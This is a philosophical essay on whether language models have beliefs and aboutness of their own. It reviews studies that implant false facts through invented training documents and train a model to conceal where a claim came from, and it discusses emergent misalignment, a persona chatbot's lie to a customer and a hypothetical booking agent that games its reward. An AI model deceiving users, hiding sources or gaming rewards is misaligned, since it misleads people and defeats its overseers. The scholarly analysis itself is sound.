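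No log of beliefs could be complete, because someone who believes that Paris is in France arguably also believes that Paris is in France or pigs can fly, and endlessly many other such claims. One solution is to log only active judgments. In a network, these would be in the activations, while the weights would hold standing beliefs, like the sleeper's belief about Denver.

The interpreter needs a theory of what gives a state its meaning in order to get from computational facts to contents. Chalmers notes that many philosophers now combine the information a state carries, which works well for perception, with how the state is used, which works better for concepts like democracy. If externalism is right, the interpreter will also need facts about the system's surroundings, though Chalmers thinks a description such as "the clear liquid around here" will usually serve in place of "water".

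Existing methods fall well short of a log. After the edit that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model did not continue "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", so the edit had probably changed a one-way association and not a belief about where the tower is. A probe tests for one proposition at a time, and training it requires already knowing whether that proposition is true. Features such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge mostly correspond to concepts rather than propositions. Some may not even correspond to concepts, since a feature that is active when a model flatters people could reflect a habit of flattery in a model that has no concept of it. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in sentences that could be entered directly in a log, but experiments have found that this reasoning often misdescribes what led to the answer.

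*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* recommends classifying an internal state by what it does. A state is a belief if it has the functions people ordinarily attribute to beliefs, and not those of desires or intentions. Three recent experiments provide some of the behavioral evidence needed to apply this test.

### Baking cakes at 450 degrees

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, gave language models false information and measured how firmly the models treated it as true. They used 24 falsehoods. The most plausible concerned events after the model's training data ended, so nothing it had learned contradicted them. Others concerned slightly earlier events or were technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The most blatant contradicted basic knowledge, for example that gravity follows an inverse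 cube law.

The researchers tried to get these claims into Llama 3.3 70B by writing persuasive prompts, editing the weights directly, or training the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that took the claim for granted. They mixed the documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages so that the model wouldn't bring up the claim all the time.

One falsehood was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers tested how widely the models applied it by asking for code for a smart oven, safety advice for commercial bakeries, and a rough estimate of what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Models that had received the prompt or the documents usually reasoned from the false temperature, while models with edited weights usually didn't.

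The prompt had a shallow effect. Prompted models often gave up the claim when the researchers told them that some of their information was false and that they should reason from first principles, or when a second model argued against the claim for four turns. Models trained on the documents usually kept the claim, unless it was one of the more blatantly false ones, and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model. Giving another model, Qwen3-32B, more time to reason made almost no difference. In one case it noted that 350°F was common advice and still settled on 450°F. But the model trained on the false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems and then correctly called it false when asked to find the error in a text. Whether it believed the law seems to depend on which task we look at.

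Slocum and colleagues also looked for signs of belief in the activations, using two kinds of probe that gave different results. They trained an ordinary truth probe on true and false answers to simple questions unrelated to the implanted claims, then applied it to those claims. The probe classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. The exceptions were the most blatantly false claims. This held for both prompted models and those trained on documents.

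For the adversarial probe, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics with no implanted claims. They trained a probe on 59 of these topics, with the implanted falsehoods labeled as false, and tested it on the remaining one. The probe usually recognized an implanted falsehood, missing only the most plausible ones from the document training. These were all of the falsehoods about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

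The results are compatible because the probes test for different things. The ordinary probe tests whether an implanted claim looks more like the truths or the falsehoods the model had already learned. The adversarial probe tests whether *any* simple difference in the activations separates implanted falsehoods from everything true. An implanted falsehood can resemble the truths much more than the ordinary falsehoods and still differ from the truths in a way that a probe trained on other implanted falsehoods can detect.

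The laboratory's success is not evidence of whether the shopkeeper believes the note is real. Similarly, Slocum and colleagues warn that a model may represent an implanted claim distinctively without disbelieving it. They found that their invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and think the adversarial probe may have detected this difference. The 20 implanted truths were meant to prevent the probe from just detecting which claims came from invented documents, but the documents about falsehoods may have differed in style from those about truths.

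The ordinary probe also has a weakness, because it classified claims as believed by prompted models that later abandoned them under questioning. Either those models briefly believed the claims, or the probe responds partly to whether the prompt has just presented them as true.

### One number behind sixteen answers

People sometimes call an event 60 percent likely and then refuse a good bet on it. If a model's answers were too inconsistent, there would be no point in attributing beliefs to it. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) measured how consistent nine models were. The models answered three kinds of question, with 500 cases of each: whether a patient should have a test for chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher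 result.

For every case, Smolin and Wilder put 16 separate prompts to the model. Three asked in different ways how probable something was, and the others asked for decisions. Some decisions came in matching sets. In one set, the model had to act if the probability was above one third, or accept a bet that won two points if the event happened and lost one if it didn't, or treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm. If *z* is the probability, the expected gain from the bet is

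2*z* − (1 − *z*) = 3*z* − 1,

which is positive when *z* is above one third. So anyone who believes that the probability is *z*, and cares only about the expected result, should decide the same way in all three versions.

Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single number *z* lay behind all 16 responses to a case. For a decision of type *j*, they supposed that

log-odds of acting = *a<sub>j</sub>* + *b<sub>j</sub>* × log-odds of *z*, with *b<sub>j</sub>* > 0.

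The log-odds of a probability *p* are log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The condition on *b<sub>j</sub>* means that a higher degree of belief always makes the action more likely. Without a restriction like this, one number could encode almost any behavior, and the fit would mean little.

They inferred *z* from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The predictions remained accurate for a type of decision and a subject that they had not used to fit the formula. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, the probability a model gave when asked had over 90 percent of the predictive power of the inferred number. Weaker models were much less predictable, and they often required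 a higher probability before acting when the decision took the form of a bet.

This is good evidence that the capable models have quasi-beliefs about such cases. Smolin and Wilder accept that a skeptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. A weather program that calculates one probability of rain and uses it to advise on umbrellas, picnics and bets would pass the same test, and Block's enormous table of replies could too. The experiment also doesn't settle what *z* is about. *z* might be about the probability that the patient has kidney disease, or the probability that a doctor would write that he does.

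### Playing Darwin

A model that plays Charles Darwin may write that light travels through an invisible ether, as physicists of his time thought. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) investigated whether a model in such a role also represents the claim as true. They used 15 characters, ten historical figures and five typical people of a period. For each character, they compared falsehoods the character would have believed with falsehoods on the same topics that the character would have rejected. They worked mostly with Llama 3.3 70B.

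They put the model into character by prompting it with a description of the character, training it on 300 answers written in character, or using Open Character Training. The prompt was enough for the model to identify itself as the character every time. Open Character Training is a longer procedure that trains a model to prefer answers fitting a description of the character's outlook, and then to describe itself in character. For comparison, they included models with emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, makes a model malicious on many other subjects.

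Sturgeon and colleagues rescaled their truth probe so that ordinary falsehoods scored 0 on average and ordinary truths scored 1. They then measured how far training moved the scores of claims that the character would have believed. They also had the model assert these claims, then asked whether it was sure, given that many experts disagreed. Separately, they checked whether the model would reason from the claims.

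| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Change in truth score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row concerns different falsehoods, and its truth score comes only from those that deny or endorse historical atrocities, which moved the most.

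After training on answers in character, the model resembled an actor. It asserted the character's errors fluently but usually gave them up when challenged, often without dropping the role. When challenged on truths the character would have known, it defended them 65 percent of the time. Open Character Training had a deeper effect, as the model also became much more likely to deny modern truths that the character's contemporaries would have rejected. If belief is a matter of degree, these models fall at different points between performing a view and holding it.

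The two studies seem to conflict on the effect of prompts. Slocum and colleagues' prompts made their ordinary probe classify false claims as true, while those of Sturgeon and colleagues hardly changed what the model represented as true. One explanation is that the first set contained arguments for a particular claim, while the second described a person for the model to play, which gives it no reason to change what it represents as true about the ether.

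### Truth, likelihood and obedience

Both studies rely on truth probes, but a probe that separates true sentences from false ones may not be detecting truth. "Paris is the capital of France" is true, but people also write it often, and it fits with everything else they write about France. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may track coherence or likelihood instead. Their results partly support this concern, because the false claims scored 0.43 after training on answers in character, although the training had added only 0.05. These claims probably scored well above ordinary falsehoods before the training, perhaps because they sound more plausible.

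A second probe, trained to detect what the character would say, used a direction almost completely unrelated to the truth probe's. This answers the worry that the truth probe detects only what the character would say. The truth probe's scores were also modestly linked to behavior. The model defended claims that scored one standard deviation below average about 7 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for claims one standard deviation above. A better test would use unpopular truths and popular falsehoods, such as the belief that Napoleon was tiny. If the score followed popularity in these cases, the probe would not be measuring what the model takes to be true.

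Behavioral tests face the objection that a model may just be following instructions. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, met this problem when they tried to train one small model, Qwen3-8B, to believe any claim they placed in a marked part of its prompt. Before training, the model often treated a false claim as an instruction, going along with it but explaining that the prompt had supplied it. After training on documents about 10,000 different claims, it treated new claims as its own knowledge in 86 percent of its responses to simple questions, up from 9 percent.

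They then rewarded the model for acting on the claim without mentioning where it came from. The model's scores improved, but Sutradhar and Roger admit that this training made the scores harder to trust, since a model that hides the source earns the same reward as one that believes the claim. They searched the activations for signs of words such as "false" and "wrong", and found no more of them than when the claim was true. This is some evidence against hidden disbelief. But when contradicted, the model gave up the claim more easily than models trained on a single claim, as one might expect if it was still partly complying.

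Telling a model to answer according to what it "actually" believes doesn't solve the problem, because that is another instruction. It is more useful to test the model where it isn't obvious what obedience would require. For example, a model that merely has orders to say that cakes bake at 450°F might not consider, when planning a bakery's maintenance budget, that the ovens would wear out sooner. Broad and unprompted use of a claim is therefore better evidence of belief than any number of direct assertions, though a sufficiently thorough pretense would look the same.

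### Whose belief is it?

Suppose one user tells a chatbot that the Pont Neuf is closed today, while another talks to the same chatbot and never mentions the bridge. The weights are the same in both conversations. If the chatbot in the first conversation now believes that the bridge is closed, the believer can't be the weights, because they would then both believe it and not believe it. It is also hard to identify the believer with a physical machine, since successive replies in one conversation can come from different machines, each of which may be serving many other people.

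Chalmers argues that people talk to a thread, his term for a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* explains the idea with an online shopping cart. Machines around the world may take turns tracking its contents, but there is still one cart, where a customer can rely on finding her books. Chalmers also compares threads to the television series *Severance*, whose characters have one set of memories at work and another at home.

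Smolin and Wilder found some support for distinguishing the beliefs in one conversation from those in another. They had two models reason about a case several times, then continued each piece of reasoning several times, asking for a probability each time. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning they followed. But responses from one conversation helped to predict those in another. Much of what a model quasi-believes is therefore common to all its conversations, and the rest develops during each one. It may be best to credit the model with believing that Paris is in France and the thread with believing that the bridge is closed.

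Beliefs might also be attributed to the characters a model plays. If a model playing Darwin talks as though the ether exists, it is natural to say that "Darwin" believes in the ether, and that the model doesn't if its truth score for the ether stays low. An interpretationist might count both descriptions as correct, since each picks out a pattern that helps predict what the model will say, either in the next line of dialogue or when challenged. When the role is trained more deeply into the model, as with Open Character Training, the two patterns start to merge, and it matters less whether we describe the character's beliefs or the model's.

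The answer also affects what a model must be able to do to believe something. Murray Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) denied that a simple question-answering program has beliefs in the proper sense, because it can't use "true" and "false" in all the ways people do. His follow-up, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), points out that such a program can't go and see whether a pot is full of water. Shanahan thinks less caution is needed as systems gain cameras, bodies and the ability to act. On this view, a system that can look up the Pont Neuf's status and correct itself is a better candidate for belief than the network it contains.

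### A game of make-believe

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, thinks that people who talk to chatbots are playing make-believe. On his account, a chatbot's output is literally meaningless but has meaning within a fiction, just as a stump can be a bear in a children's game. The chatbot believes that the Pont Neuf is closed only within the fiction, as Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street only in the stories. People can still learn from the chatbot's output, because what is true in the fiction can indicate what is true outside it. Mallory calls this quasi-testimony and compares it to learning from a scientific instrument.

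Fictionalism explains why people so readily speak of chatbots as thinking and wanting, even if they would deny, when asked, that chatbots do either. Fictionalists also don't have to decide who the believer is, since a fiction can have whatever characters its audience likes. Their claim that the output is literally meaningless is harder to accept if the word "Paris" on an accidental photocopy still refers to Paris. But a fictionalist could accept that the words have their usual meanings and say that only the speaker is fictional.

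The theory has more trouble with systems that act. Dung and Thormann (2026) call people "inflationists" if they think mental states play a key role in explaining what language models can do. An inflationist will point to the code for the smart oven. If the model sets the oven to 450°F and nobody reads the code, the cake burns even though there is no audience to imagine anything. A fictionalist can explain the setting by the model's weights and activations, without mentioning belief. But Slocum and colleagues could predict the oven's temperature, the safety advice and the maintenance budget all by supposing that the model believed one false claim. That is hard to explain if the belief exists only in users' imagination.

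### When a false answer is a lie

On the usual account, someone lies by asserting what she believes to be false, usually in order to mislead. So if a chatbot tells a customer that the hotel by the Pont Neuf has rooms when it is full, the chatbot has lied only if it believes the hotel is full. It might instead have out-of-date information, or have no settled view and give a different answer if asked again. The sentence would be the same in each case, but the developer would need to update the records if they were out of date, make the model's answers more consistent if it had no settled view, and change its goals or incentives if it was lying.

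Smolin and Wilder point out that tests for dishonesty depend on this distinction. MASK, a 2025 test of whether models lie, relies on the assumption that researchers can find out what a model believes and compare its statements with that. The assumption seems reasonable for capable models and simple questions, where the probability a model gives predicts most of its decisions. It would be better supported if the same agent, booking through its own tools, avoided the hotel because it was full. The assumption is weakest for a model like the one trained on the false law of gravity, which used the law in one task and rejected it in another. If that model tells a student that gravity follows an inverse cube law, it is unclear whether the model has any belief that the statement could contradict.

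The model that recommends baking cakes at 450°F is wrong but probably not lying, since nothing in its behavior suggests that it believes otherwise. A model playing Darwin says things it seems to represent as false, but it isn't lying to a user who asked for the performance, just as an actor isn't lying to an audience. The case is harder when the user doesn't know that the model is playing a character. Suppose a company instructs a model to play Anna, a travel agent who lives in Paris, and a customer asks whether she can see the Seine from her window. The answer "Yes, I'm looking at it now" is sincere if the speaker is Anna, who believes it, but it is a lie if the speaker is the model and the model represents itself as having no window. A fictionalist will say that only the company has lied, because it knows there is no Anna and has hidden this from the customer. In Chalmers's vocabulary,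 we can call the answer a quasi-lie. That is enough for an engineer who wants to prevent such answers, but it leaves open whether anyone other than the company is to blame.

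## Whether a made thing can have aboutness of its own

If the chatbot Anna deceives a customer, many people would say that only the company can be to blame, because a chatbot has only the aims and meanings that people give it. People usually reason the same way about John Haugeland's automated encyclopedia, a reference work loaded into a computer that answers typed questions. Its sentences about Paris seem to mean something only because people wrote and consult them. Dennett and Haugeland say that it "has no goals of its own", apart from the artificial one of answering correctly.

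Giving the machine more independent goals doesn't obviously give it aboutness of its own. Dennett and Haugeland next consider a chess computer that tries to beat its opponent and hide its plans. Some of its states are about the position on the board, and others are about moves it might make. Most people would still call it a toy whose aboutness comes from us. Whether engineers could change this verdict by adding something to the machine depends on why people call its aboutness borrowed.

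### A child who hears about Paris

People give at least three reasons for thinking that a machine's aboutness is derived: someone designed the machine, someone wrote the text it contains or learned from, and someone interprets what it produces. All three also apply to a guidebook. Comparing the machine with a four-year-old in Lyon who has never left the city and learns the word "Paris" from her grandmother helps show which of these reasons matter.

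Nobody designed the girl, but suppose an engineer built an exact replica of her, atom by atom. Swampman is also a replica, but lightning made him by accident. If he could think, it is hard to see why the engineer's replica couldn't. If he couldn't, the reason would be that he has no history, and having a designer wouldn't put the engineer's replica in a worse position. So design alone doesn't make aboutness derived.

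Design matters more when the designer decides what a particular state means, as the owner of a coin machine does. The people who built the encyclopedia did this for every entry. Engineers who train a language model choose the shape of the network, the training text and what to reward, but they don't choose which activations will correspond to Paris, and researchers have to look for these afterwards. Makers also don't always determine what a thing is for. Dennett imagines someone who tries to make a pocket watch and produces a useless watch that makes a superb paperweight.

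The girl got the name from other people, as most people who use a name do, but this doesn't make the aboutness of their thoughts derived in the way a guidebook's is. A text-only model depends more on other people's words than she does, because she learned "milk" and "stairs" through contact with actual milk and stairs. The difference is real but one of degree, and it is smaller for a model that receives images and uses tools.

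People also interpret the girl. When she first says something like "Paris", her grandmother takes her to mean the city, possibly before she does. The important question is whether a state would be about anything if nobody interpreted it. Suppose a booking agent discovers that a hotel has closed, records this, and reserves a room elsewhere. The record has affected what the agent does before anyone reads it. A sentence in a guidebook has no such effect until someone reads it.

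The girl differs from the guidebook mainly in that she uses her own thoughts, as when she asks to visit Paris and looks for it on a map. Someone who calls the booking agent's aboutness borrowed can reply that the agent uses its records only for the company's ends. Dennett's best-known argument on this subject is that people are in the same position.

### Asleep until 2401

Suppose a woman wants to see the twenty-fifth century and can live that long only by hibernating in a capsule until 2401. The capsule will need power and protection for about four hundred years, and she can't count on her descendants to provide them. If she puts it in a fixed building, someone may run a freeway through the site. So she builds a giant robot to carry the capsule around.

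She will be unconscious, so the robot has to find energy, recognize danger and make its own plans. Other people have had the same idea, and their robots compete with hers for fuel, so it must also judge when to form alliances. It may begin projects that take a century. Another robot might even persuade it to do something that gets its owner killed. Dennett then argues as follows:

1. The robot exists only to protect its owner. Anyone who thinks that made things have only derived aboutness must say so of this robot too, however well it plans.
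2. Human beings stand to their genes as the robot stands to its owner. Natural selection shaped people as what the biologist Richard Dawkins calls survival machines, which preserve genes that can't perceive or plan for themselves.
3. People can pursue aims that do nothing for their genes, but the robot can also stray from its owner's aims, so this is no difference between them.
4. So if the robot's aboutness is derived, human aboutness is derived as well.

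Dennett (1994) recalls in *Postscript, 1994* that he was surprised when philosophers dismissed the suggestion as too radical, since the biology behind it isn't controversial. But a philosopher can accept the biology and still resist Dennett's use of it. The argument shows at most that people and the robot have the same kind of aboutness. Dennett concludes that both have derived aboutness, but someone who is certain that people have original aboutness can conclude that the robot has it too. In that case, a thing could have aboutness of its own even though someone made it to serve her purposes.

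### What genes have to lend

In *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006), Adams and Aizawa find four claims in Dennett's discussion: humans lack original intentionality, they have only the derived kind, there is no distinction between the two, and original intentionality doesn't exist. They argue that he establishes none of these for the contents of thoughts. The claims are also hard to reconcile, since saying that humans have only the derived kind means little if the two kinds don't differ.

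Adams and Aizawa say that even if people are born with some knowledge, it doesn't consist of representations that genes use. A guidebook represents Paris to its readers, but no gene consults a woman's thoughts about Paris. This is a good reason not to treat her thoughts like a guidebook. But it also applies to the robot's states, because the robot's owner is unconscious and doesn't consult them either.

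Adams and Aizawa think that words and street signs get their content from thoughts. They add that even if thoughts got their content from language instead, some content would still be underived. For example, vervet monkeys' calls might mean "predator above" or "predator below" without the monkeys intending to say anything, and the content of those calls would then be underived.

Dennett traces our intentionality back to natural selection, which seems to have no meanings of its own. He called it an embarrassment that our aboutness should come from genes, which have aboutness only figuratively. He answered that natural selection can respond to reasons without representing them. It preserved hearts because they pump blood, not because they make a rhythmic sound. He concluded that if anything has original intentionality, natural selection does. But natural selection can favor hearts because they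 pump blood without having a thought about blood.

In *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"*, Dennett (2009) discusses a nineteenth-century critic's complaint that, according to Darwin, one can make a perfect and beautiful machine without knowing how to make it. Dennett thinks Darwin was right about this. If so, a process without thoughts could presumably also make something that thinks. Natural selection would then have produced human aboutness, and people wouldn't have borrowed it from anything.

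Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, makes a related objection. His shirt is white partly because he managed not to spill coffee on it that morning, but nobody would say its color is derived from his care. A cause can help explain a property without the property being derived from it. Nanay thinks a computer's aboutness is derived in a stronger sense, because the programmer's design is enough to explain the computer's function. Dennett's argument requires natural selection to be enough to explain the function of minds in the same way.

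Philosophers dispute whether natural selection can explain an individual's traits. Suppose a mutation gives a hare better hearing and her daughter inherits it, while a fox catches the hare's brother, who lacks it. Elliott Sober would say that the mutation and inheritance explain the daughter's good hearing, and that her uncle's death has nothing to do with it. Karen Neander replies that selection does help to explain traits when changes accumulate over many generations, and Dennett's position depends on her being right.

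Nanay argues that even this wouldn't be enough. To say that a woman's heart is for pumping blood because selection favored hearts that pumped blood, we need a way to tell that hers is the same type of organ as her ancestors'. We can't go by shape, since fish hearts and bird hearts differ and some hearts are malformed. We can't go by descent alone, because an eagle's wing descends from an ancient amphibian's foreleg. Going by function would be circular, because function is what we're trying to explain. This serious problem affects every theory that bases function on history, including Millikan's. The shirt example is a more direct objection to Dennett.

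Nanay says that none of this shows that computers can't think. He even calls it increasingly promising to argue that their aboutness isn't derived, because some systems acquire impressive abilities that nobody built in. He wrote that in 2006, and the point is much stronger now. A programmer's design may explain the function of every part of the encyclopedia, but not the function of a particular pattern of activations in a trained network. The training program does more to explain that, and it has no thoughts about Paris from which the pattern could derive its aboutness. But unlike natural selection, the training program works on text written by people who do have thoughts about Paris.

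### Goals that somebody else chose

The remark that the encyclopedia has no goals of its own suggests a further requirement. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) defends a demanding version of it for moral responsibility, arguing that only an agent that can make commitments is responsible for what it does. Someone who lies has committed herself to a course of action and can be asked to answer for it, but someone who knocks over a vase during a seizure has made no such commitment. Keshet argues that commitment requires both intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to regard one's actions as one's own, and that language models have neither.

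The title refers to the partly random way a model's tokens are usually picked. Keshet points out that this randomness doesn't amount to authorship, though it may look like choosing between alternatives. A model that reasons at length may write several explanations and select the most common one, but in his view it still hasn't recognized any of them as a reason or endorsed a conclusion.

Keshet is right that a random draw isn't a choice, but engineers can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, and he would still say the model chooses nothing. So his conclusion depends on the claim that the calculation before the draw involves no reasons. He supports this by describing the calculation as a statistical mapping from inputs to outputs. But a complete description of a Parisian's neurons wouldn't mention reasons either, and we don't infer from this that she never acts for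 a reason.

Keshet argues that a model's aboutness is only derived, drawing on Searle's Chinese Room and Harnad's grounding problem and comparing the model to a thermometer. He says a thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C has malfunctioned but hasn't made a mistake, because the reading means nothing to it. He calls aboutness intrinsic if it has meaning for the subject and doesn't depend on outside interpretation. It isn't clear what "for the subject" requires. If it requires consciousness, the argument depends on a theory of consciousness that Keshet doesn't provide. If it requires only that the system itself rely on the state, an AI booking agent might qualify.

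Keshet also describes training as learning to predict human text, with the model generating text only afterwards, but this is true only of the first stage. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. A model trained this way on thousands of bookings may try a second website when the first fails, or look for another hotel when one is full. It behaves as though it has the goal of making a reservation.

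If a thing's own goals can't come from anyone or anything else, that goal isn't the model's own, because the developers chose what to reward. But people don't meet that standard either. Evolution gave them hunger, and parents and teachers rewarded them for learning to read. Many adults want things only because somebody once praised them for wanting them.

A more reasonable standard is that the system itself must pursue the goal, in different ways as circumstances change. If the goal also differs from what the developers wanted, that is some evidence that it is the system's own. Suppose they reward an agent for confirmed reservations because they want satisfied customers, and the agent learns to get confirmations by booking hotels that customers hate. The difference counts only if the agent would find new ways to get confirmations when the old ones stopped working, because a broken thermostat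 also does what nobody wanted. By this standard, some agents trained with rewards probably have goals of their own, and the chess computer may too.

They could answer that it doesn't matter to the computer whether it wins. An animal that fails to find food goes hungry, but a failed booking does the agent no evident harm. Training changes a model's weights after a failure, but that doesn't necessarily harm the model. This is the best argument that present models have no goals of their own in the sense that animals do. It would apply less clearly to the sleeper's robot, which stops working if it runs out of power.

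*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* uses the cautious term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue goals with some independence while its objectives and limits still come from human design and use. The term fits a booking agent, but it doesn't settle what the agent's states are about. For example, a courier's employer may choose every address she visits, but her belief that the Louvre is on the Right Bank is still her own.

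Aboutness probably doesn't require present goals. A woman so depressed that she wants nothing can still remember Paris. Her memories may have acquired their content when she did want things, as a theory based on past functions would predict. Someone who thinks that aboutness comes from experience will say that her goals never mattered. Keshet's requirement that agents regard their actions as their own also excludes babies, who seem to see their mothers and want milk. He can accept this, because babies aren't responsible for what they do, but then his requirement is a test of responsibility rather than of aboutness.

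### Before there was anything to mean

Even if a made thing can have aboutness of its own, it must lack it at first. A network starts with random weights, which represent nothing. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* examines how any physical system goes from representing nothing to having its first representation. Before language models, every thinking creature that scientists studied could already represent things when the research began. Language models perform well at many tasks, but it is unclear whether they have made this transition.

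The paper's question is about states that stand for a particular thing, that the system uses according to what they are about, and that can be wrong by a standard within the system's own organization. It isn't about mere information or statistical encodings such as the vector for "Paris", which compress patterns in data. A more complicated encoding isn't automatically a representation in this sense, because its use may still depend only on its position among other encodings.

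The automated encyclopedia fails this test because, if a misprint makes Lyon the capital of France, nothing in the encyclopedia treats this as an error. A frog that swallows a pellet and snaps at the next one may also fail, if the test requires it to register its mistake. A booking agent that corrects its record after its reservation is rejected comes closer to passing than the frog does. The agent raises the old question about Texas and "Texas" again, which here is whether it uses the record because the record is about a hotel or because of which words usually follow such a record.

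*The Presupposition Problem* makes the same objection to Dretske's account of learning as to teleosemantics. Learning to use a state as a sign of something seems to require a system already organized to use signs.

Representation may have begun less sharply than the objection requires. Latin gradually became French without a first French speaker whose parents spoke only Latin. Similarly, a network might come to depend on a state, and the state might come to track something, through small steps that no one could sort into those before and those after the first representation. This reply allows for a gradual origin but doesn't identify the steps.

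A network's history is at least easier to study than the evolution of the frog. Researchers can save copies of a network throughout its training and test in each copy whether altering a state changes what the network does, which nobody can do for the stages of the frog's evolution. For Othello-GPT, they could find out roughly when the record of the board began to guide its moves.

One problem that Fodor raised for Dretske's theory also doesn't arise for networks. Fodor questioned whether a child's learning period has a definite end, after which her states have fixed meanings and she can make mistakes. Any such line is arbitrary for a child, but a language model's training does stop, and its weights usually stay fixed after that. Dretske told Dennett that an artifact couldn't have original intentionality at the moment of its creation but could acquire it by learning. A trained network is a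 natural candidate, provided that training counts as the network's own learning. If human raters decide which answers to reward, the network's states may still derive their meaning from the raters' thoughts, just as a child's would from her teacher's.

### What people would owe it

Something has moral status if people should take account of it for its own sake. A baby has moral status but isn't responsible for anything, so Keshet's argument that models aren't responsible doesn't show that they lack moral status. He holds a model's designers, its users and the institutions around it responsible for what it does, so on his view the company is to blame for Anna's false answer.

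According to a common view, only a conscious being, and perhaps only one that can suffer or enjoy things, has moral status. If that is right, original aboutness isn't enough for moral status. An unconscious robot might have beliefs about Paris that didn't get their aboutness from anyone else, and breaking it still wouldn't wrong it. Aboutness isn't obviously necessary either, since a creature that felt only pain would matter morally even if its pain wasn't about anything. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* similarly warns that a system's ability to plan and act doesn't automatically give it experiences, a welfare or moral status.

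If all original aboutness comes from consciousness, as Searle and Kriegel think, then any machine with aboutness of its own would be conscious, and so might have moral status. But people would still have to find out first whether a particular machine was conscious.

A rival view bases moral status on desires or goals, with or without experiences, so it matters a great deal whose goals they are. If a booking agent's goal of getting a reservation belongs only to the company, stopping the agent frustrates only the company, but if the goal is the agent's own, stopping it frustrates the agent, although a desire for a hotel reservation may carry little moral weight. A proponent of this view can also require that success or failure matter to the agent, in which case present models would probably not qualify.

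Others think a being's moral status depends on its relationships, such as its place in a family or community. On that view, people might come to owe something to a chatbot they had lived with for years, and it would matter little where its words got their meaning.

These views differ most sharply if Rosenberg is right that nothing is about anything. He accepts that people are conscious, so they would still have moral status if consciousness were enough for it. But if moral status required desires, nobody would have it, because desires are about things and so, on his view, nobody has any.
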